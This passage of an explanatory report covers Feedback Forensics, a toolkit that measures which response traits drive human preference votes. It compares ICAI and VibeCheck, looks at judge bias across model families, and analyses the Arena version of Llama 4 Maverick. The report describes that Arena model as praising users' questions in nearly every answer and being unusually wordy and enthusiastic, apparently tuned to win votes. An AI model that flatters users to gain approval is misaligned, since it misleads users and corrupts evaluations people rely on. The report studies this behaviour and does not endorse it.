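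The other two tools had to run separately for each group, and their results were hard to compare. VibeCheck returned at least eight traits for each group, with no trait name shared between groups. ICAI tested 400 principles per group, and its filter kept three for experts and five for non-experts, mostly variations on "more detailed". The judge predicted the votes no better with ICAI's constitutions than without them. The tools were still useful for finding traits missing from the standard list, such as level of detail.

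The team then had VibeCheck score the ten strongest traits from the expert votes. The two tools agreed on the direction of eight. The exceptions were verbosity, which scored 0.23 in Feedback Forensics and practically zero in VibeCheck, and conciseness, which scored -0.25 and 0.01 respectively. Factual correctness counts as an agreement, although it scored 0.20 in Feedback Forensics and 0.00 in VibeCheck. So the tools in effect differ on three traits, and two of them, verbosity and conciseness, concern the toolkit's most prominent finding.

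Findeis and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. VibeCheck's result on length is probably wrong. Style control, which counts tokens instead of using a judge, also finds a strong effect of length, though on Arena votes. GPT-4o-mini matched human choices on verbosity about 91% of the time in the earlier check, so it can recognise the longer response when prompted by the toolkit. The team had to write its own VibeCheck version of each trait, as a scale with a high and a low end, and the wording may have caused the discrepancy. Counting the words in the 1,000 pairs would show which result on length is right.

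### From a list of traits to a decision

Even a perfect list of traits would not show how a voter chooses between a more accurate response and a shorter one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which Findeis co-wrote, makes this objection to ICAI. ICAI's constitutions list principles but contain no rule for weighing them against one another. The language model that applies the constitution has to supply that rule, and may draw on its own preferences.

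They measured how much this matters by changing only how the principles were combined. In one method, a language model read the constitution and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. Across three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six models, the two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. On new pairs of responses, the language model matched 64.5% of the human votes and the majority vote matched 60.7%, where guessing would match 50%.

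Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and the majority rule explained 64.6% of the votes, against 65.5% for the language model. Better wording removed most of the language model's advantage, which suggests the model had been making up for vague principles. Both methods still failed to explain about a third of the votes.

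They also tried decision trees, which apply principles one after another and are easy to follow. These did worse than the majority rule with both sets of principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles exactly, or at least 16,384 for 29 principles. A small tree can represent "accuracy first, then brevity" but not a balance of many weak considerations. If human votes are more like such a balance, no short, readable set of rules will reproduce them well.

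They also found that when two different models applied the same principle and both judged it relevant, the models chose the same response only about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for one model run twice. A Feedback Forensics trait score therefore also depends partly on which model applies the rule, although the toolkit's labels may be more stable because its traits are mostly plainer than ICAI's principles.

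Other researchers have tried to improve the principles themselves. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that ICAI's principles often fit only the pair they were derived from. It proposes keeping the most central principle from each group of similar ones, rather than a random one as ICAI does. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) object that ICAI asks for an explanation of each vote in a single pass, although a person may weigh several considerations at once. They have a language model stage a debate about each pair between different personas, collect the competing reasons, and derive principles from them. In tests on creative-writing preferences, *Democratic ICAI* reports a more nuanced account of the votes than ICAI's. However, the reasons are still a model's guesses, and generating more of them doesn't reveal what the voter was thinking.

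*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes an alternative, a constitution based on reasons and values that people stated themselves. Survey participants preferred this constitution as a whole to one from ICAI, but when they rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

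## How do models differ, and what set the Arena version of Llama 4 apart?

The trait labels that Feedback Forensics compares with votes can also show how models' responses differ. In the revised paper, Findeis and colleagues compared ten models: four Claude models from Anthropic, three ChatGPT models from OpenAI and three Gemini models from Google. They gave each model the same 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, hand-checked to remove offensive content and personal information. They paired each response with GPT-4o's response to the same prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the pairs. A positive strength means a model shows a trait more often than GPT-4o does.

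| Model | Bold and italics | Verbosity | Compliments to the user | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.42 | -0.26 | -0.07 | -0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | -0.02 | -0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | -0.04 | -0.05 | -0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 | -0.01 | -0.15 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.50 | -0.85 | -0.10 | -0.28 |
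| GPT-5.3-Chat | -0.43 | -0.58 | 0.00 | -0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.38 | -0.03 | -0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.03 | -0.07 |

These scores measure how often a model differs from GPT-4o, but not by how much. A model whose answers are each one sentence longer than GPT-4o's could get the same verbosity score as one whose answers are three times as long.

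### How stable is a model family?

The biggest change in the table is between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat. The score for bold and italics fell from 0.69 to -0.50, and verbosity fell from 0.23 to -0.85. The judge recorded a length difference in almost every pair, so -0.85 means GPT-5.1-Chat gave a shorter answer than GPT-4o to about nine in ten prompts. GPT-5.3-Chat regained some of that length but still used little bold type.

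Claude models changed more gradually, using more bold type and structure with each release. Google's models kept their heavy formatting, but their score for compliments fell from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about zero for its successors. The latest models in all three families compliment users about as often as GPT-4o does.

Findeis and colleagues measured the stability of each model family by taking the largest difference between any two of its models on each trait, then averaging over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though OpenAI released its three models closer together. Most of ChatGPT's figure comes from one release. A calculation from the paper's tables gives an average change per trait of about 0.25 from GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat, and only 0.09 from GPT-5.1-Chat to GPT-5.3-Chat. Three models are too few to show that OpenAI's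 models are generally less stable.

In the first version of the paper, Findeis and colleagues tested a different set of six models, including xAI's Grok 4. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok 4 used personal pronouns much more (0.61) and was the only one of the six that clearly admitted uncertainty more often (0.37). That version also included GPT-5, which scored -0.65 for bold and italics, while GPT-5-Chat, a separate model despite the similar name, later scored 0.69. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both versions, and none of their scores differs by more than 0.06, which suggests that the measurements are repeatable when the judge stays the same.

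The Feedback Forensics web app compares 28 models, including several from Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI. Its newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released successors. The scores are best read as a history of how the model families changed over about a year.

### What happens with a different judge?

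Gemini 2.5 Flash may have favoured Google's own models. To check, Findeis and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 label all 4,971 usable pairs again. They avoided an OpenAI judge because every pair includes a response from GPT-4o, so the judge would always have been assessing a model from its own family.

The two judges ranked the ten models in mostly the same order. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. Even with a single judge, drawing a new sample of the pairs would give a correlation of only about 0.93. The change in ChatGPT's style was just as clear with the Claude judge. Its score for bold and italics fell from 0.62 to -0.64, and its score for verbosity fell from 0.22 to -0.85.

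Individual scores were less reliable. The Gemini judge scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's politeness at 0.47, clearly above GPT-4o, while the Claude judge scored it at -0.22, below GPT-4o. Most of this gap probably reflects a general difference in how the two judges score politeness, rather than favouritism. The Gemini judge's politeness scores were higher than the Claude judge's by an average of 0.40 for Google's three models, but also by 0.30 for the three ChatGPT models, so only the extra 0.10 is specific to Google's models. In the human validation study, the two people's agreement on when politeness was relevant was also barely better than chance.

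Conclusions about Google's models depend on the choice of judge. In the Gemini judge's scores, politeness fell by 0.65 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, more than any other trait in that family. The fall was only 0.20 in the Claude judge's scores. The fall in compliments is much better supported, since it appears in both judges' scores, which were close for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.55 and 0.49).

Findeis and colleagues repeated the subtraction for every trait, using the ChatGPT models as a baseline because neither judge belongs to that family. Changing the judge typically shifted the difference between two families on a trait by about 0.1, but by as much as 0.54 for "provides conclusions without full reasoning". The shifts went in both directions and nearly cancelled out across the 40 traits. On average, the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models'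 scores by 0.016, relative to ChatGPT's. Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether a judge prefers its own family or interprets a trait in a way that suits that family's style. They recommend using a judge from another company to check any difference between families on a single trait.

They also changed their main figure because of this test. An earlier version included casual language, a trait on which one judge gave GPT-5.1-Chat a score of 0.03 and the other gave it 0.63. Family bias can't easily explain that gap, because neither judge is an OpenAI model. They replaced the trait with "includes more ethical considerations", on which the judges agree and the models hardly differ. The paper explains the replacement and prints both judges' scores, but a reader who looks only at the main figure will think the judges agree more than they do.

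ChatGPT still changed the most when the spread within each family is recalculated from the Claude judge's scores. The spread is about 0.44 for ChatGPT, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini. But the Claude judge's scores show a larger change from GPT-5.1-Chat to GPT-5.3-Chat, about 0.20 per trait, so the first release may be less exceptional than the Gemini judge's scores suggest.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

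Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for the model, ahead of GPT-4o and just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. Testers then noticed that the model on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one they could download. Users complained that the leaderboard version's answers were wordy and full of emojis.

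Within days, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and described the model as a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena.

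The public model then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, and the gaps between scores were often marginal, according to a 12 April update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. By other measures, it was reasonably strong for its time. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses an index that combines many benchmarks and ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. By 2026 it had fallen to 160th of 248.

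Meta had also tested many other models on the leaderboard without announcing them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4. They found that LMArena let a few large companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked, with no guarantee that the ranked model was the one the public could use. (Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.)

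This practice raises scores even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good models whose scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in style, choosing the winner also selects the style that voters like most. Training on Arena data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. None of this shows how Meta produced the experimental Maverick, but a company in Meta's position could have fitted a model's personality to the voters.

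### Comparing a model that nobody could use

Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental version (the "arena model") when they studied it, so they could not collect the new answers that an ordinary benchmark needs. Instead, they took its old answers from the battles that LMArena had released, gave the same prompts to the downloadable version (the "public model") and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the resulting pairs. Both versions of the paper report the same scores.

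The first column of scores in the table below compares the arena model with the public one. The other two columns come from the sample of 2024 Arena votes. The last column, converted from kappa, shows how often the response with more of the trait won when the judge found a difference.

| Trait | Arena model against public model | Strength in 2024 votes | Share of 2024 votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
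| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 | 58% |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 | 56% |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.03 | 58% |
| More active engagement | 0.95 | 0.01 | 51% |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | -0.01 | 48% |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 | 0.02 | 56% |
| More casual language | 0.83 | 0.02 | 60% |
| More formal language | -0.37 | 0.03 | 53% |
| More concise | -0.75 | -0.09 | 40% |

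A strength of 0.97 is close to the maximum. It means the judge picked the arena model as the wordier one in 970 to 985 of every 1,000 pairs, and the public model in at most 15. The score of 0.92 for compliments is more surprising. In the 2024 Arena data, the judge found any difference in compliments in only 17% of pairs, but here it picked the arena model as the more complimentary one in at least 92%, so that model must have praised the user's question in nearly every answer.

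These differences are far larger than most of those between companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most complimentary of the ten models in the main comparison, scored 0.55 against GPT-4o, though this is only a rough comparison because the reference models differ. The paper's most secure result is probably that Meta's two versions behaved very differently. Findeis and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with the Claude judge, but in the test on ten models the two judges differed by at most 0.10 on verbosity, 0.11 on compliments and 0.27 on enthusiasm. They differed by up to 0.42 on formality, so that result is less certain.

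The paper gives no score for emojis, although they were one of the main complaints. It lists only the ten highest and ten lowest scores, and emojis are in neither list, so their score must be between 0.01 and 0.83. That range is too wide to show whether the Arena version used emojis in most answers or hardly more often than the public version did. Anyone could calculate the exact score from the public annotations.

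The comparison also can't show what caused the differences. Meta may have trained the two versions differently, or the arena model may have had standing instructions to be chatty.

### Did the personality win the votes?

Voters never compared the arena model with the public one. Findeis and colleagues generated the second response in each pair afterwards, so the scores measure how the two versions differ, but not which difference made voters choose the arena model.

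In the 2024 votes, compliments and enthusiasm had strengths of only 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.16 for verbosity and 0.17 for structured formatting. This indirect evidence might suggest that the arena model won because its responses were long and well formatted, and that the flattery didn't matter.

That conclusion is premature, because rare traits always get low strengths. Few pairs in the 2024 data differed in compliments or enthusiasm, but the arena model almost always showed these traits. In pairs that differed in a given trait, the more enthusiastic response won about 58% of the time, as did the longer one, and the more complimentary response won 56%. Casual language did slightly better than enthusiasm or compliments. If voters in 2025 reacted the same way, flattery in every answer could have helped about as much as length.

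These percentages can't be added up because the traits often occur together. Voters who enjoyed an occasional compliment might have tired of one in every reply. The arena model may also have been better in ways unrelated to personality. Factual correctness isn't among the ten highest or lowest scores, though the judge is weakest on that trait.

The battles are a better source, since they include the real votes. The web app has a dataset called "LMArena (Llama4 special)", which combines the Arena results with the public model's responses. But its description includes no scores for the votes, and neither version of the paper reports any. The next step would be to compare the traits of each of the arena model's answers with those of the answer it competed against, and check whether it won more often when it was, say, more complimentary. This might not settle the question, because if the model's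 answers are almost always longer, warmer and more enthusiastic than its opponents', few pairs will differ in only one of these traits. A better test would be an experiment that removes the compliments from half of the answers, leaves everything else unchanged and has people vote again.

### A comparison with discovered traits

In his thesis, Findeis compared 60 pairs of reports on Hurricane Harvey that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini had written from tweets. Using traits that the toolkit generated for these pairs, he found that GPT-4o-mini was more analytical (0.70) and Gemini more dramatic (0.53). A second run on 188 pairs, in which both models worked from the same labelled tweets, gave similar results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge in both runs.
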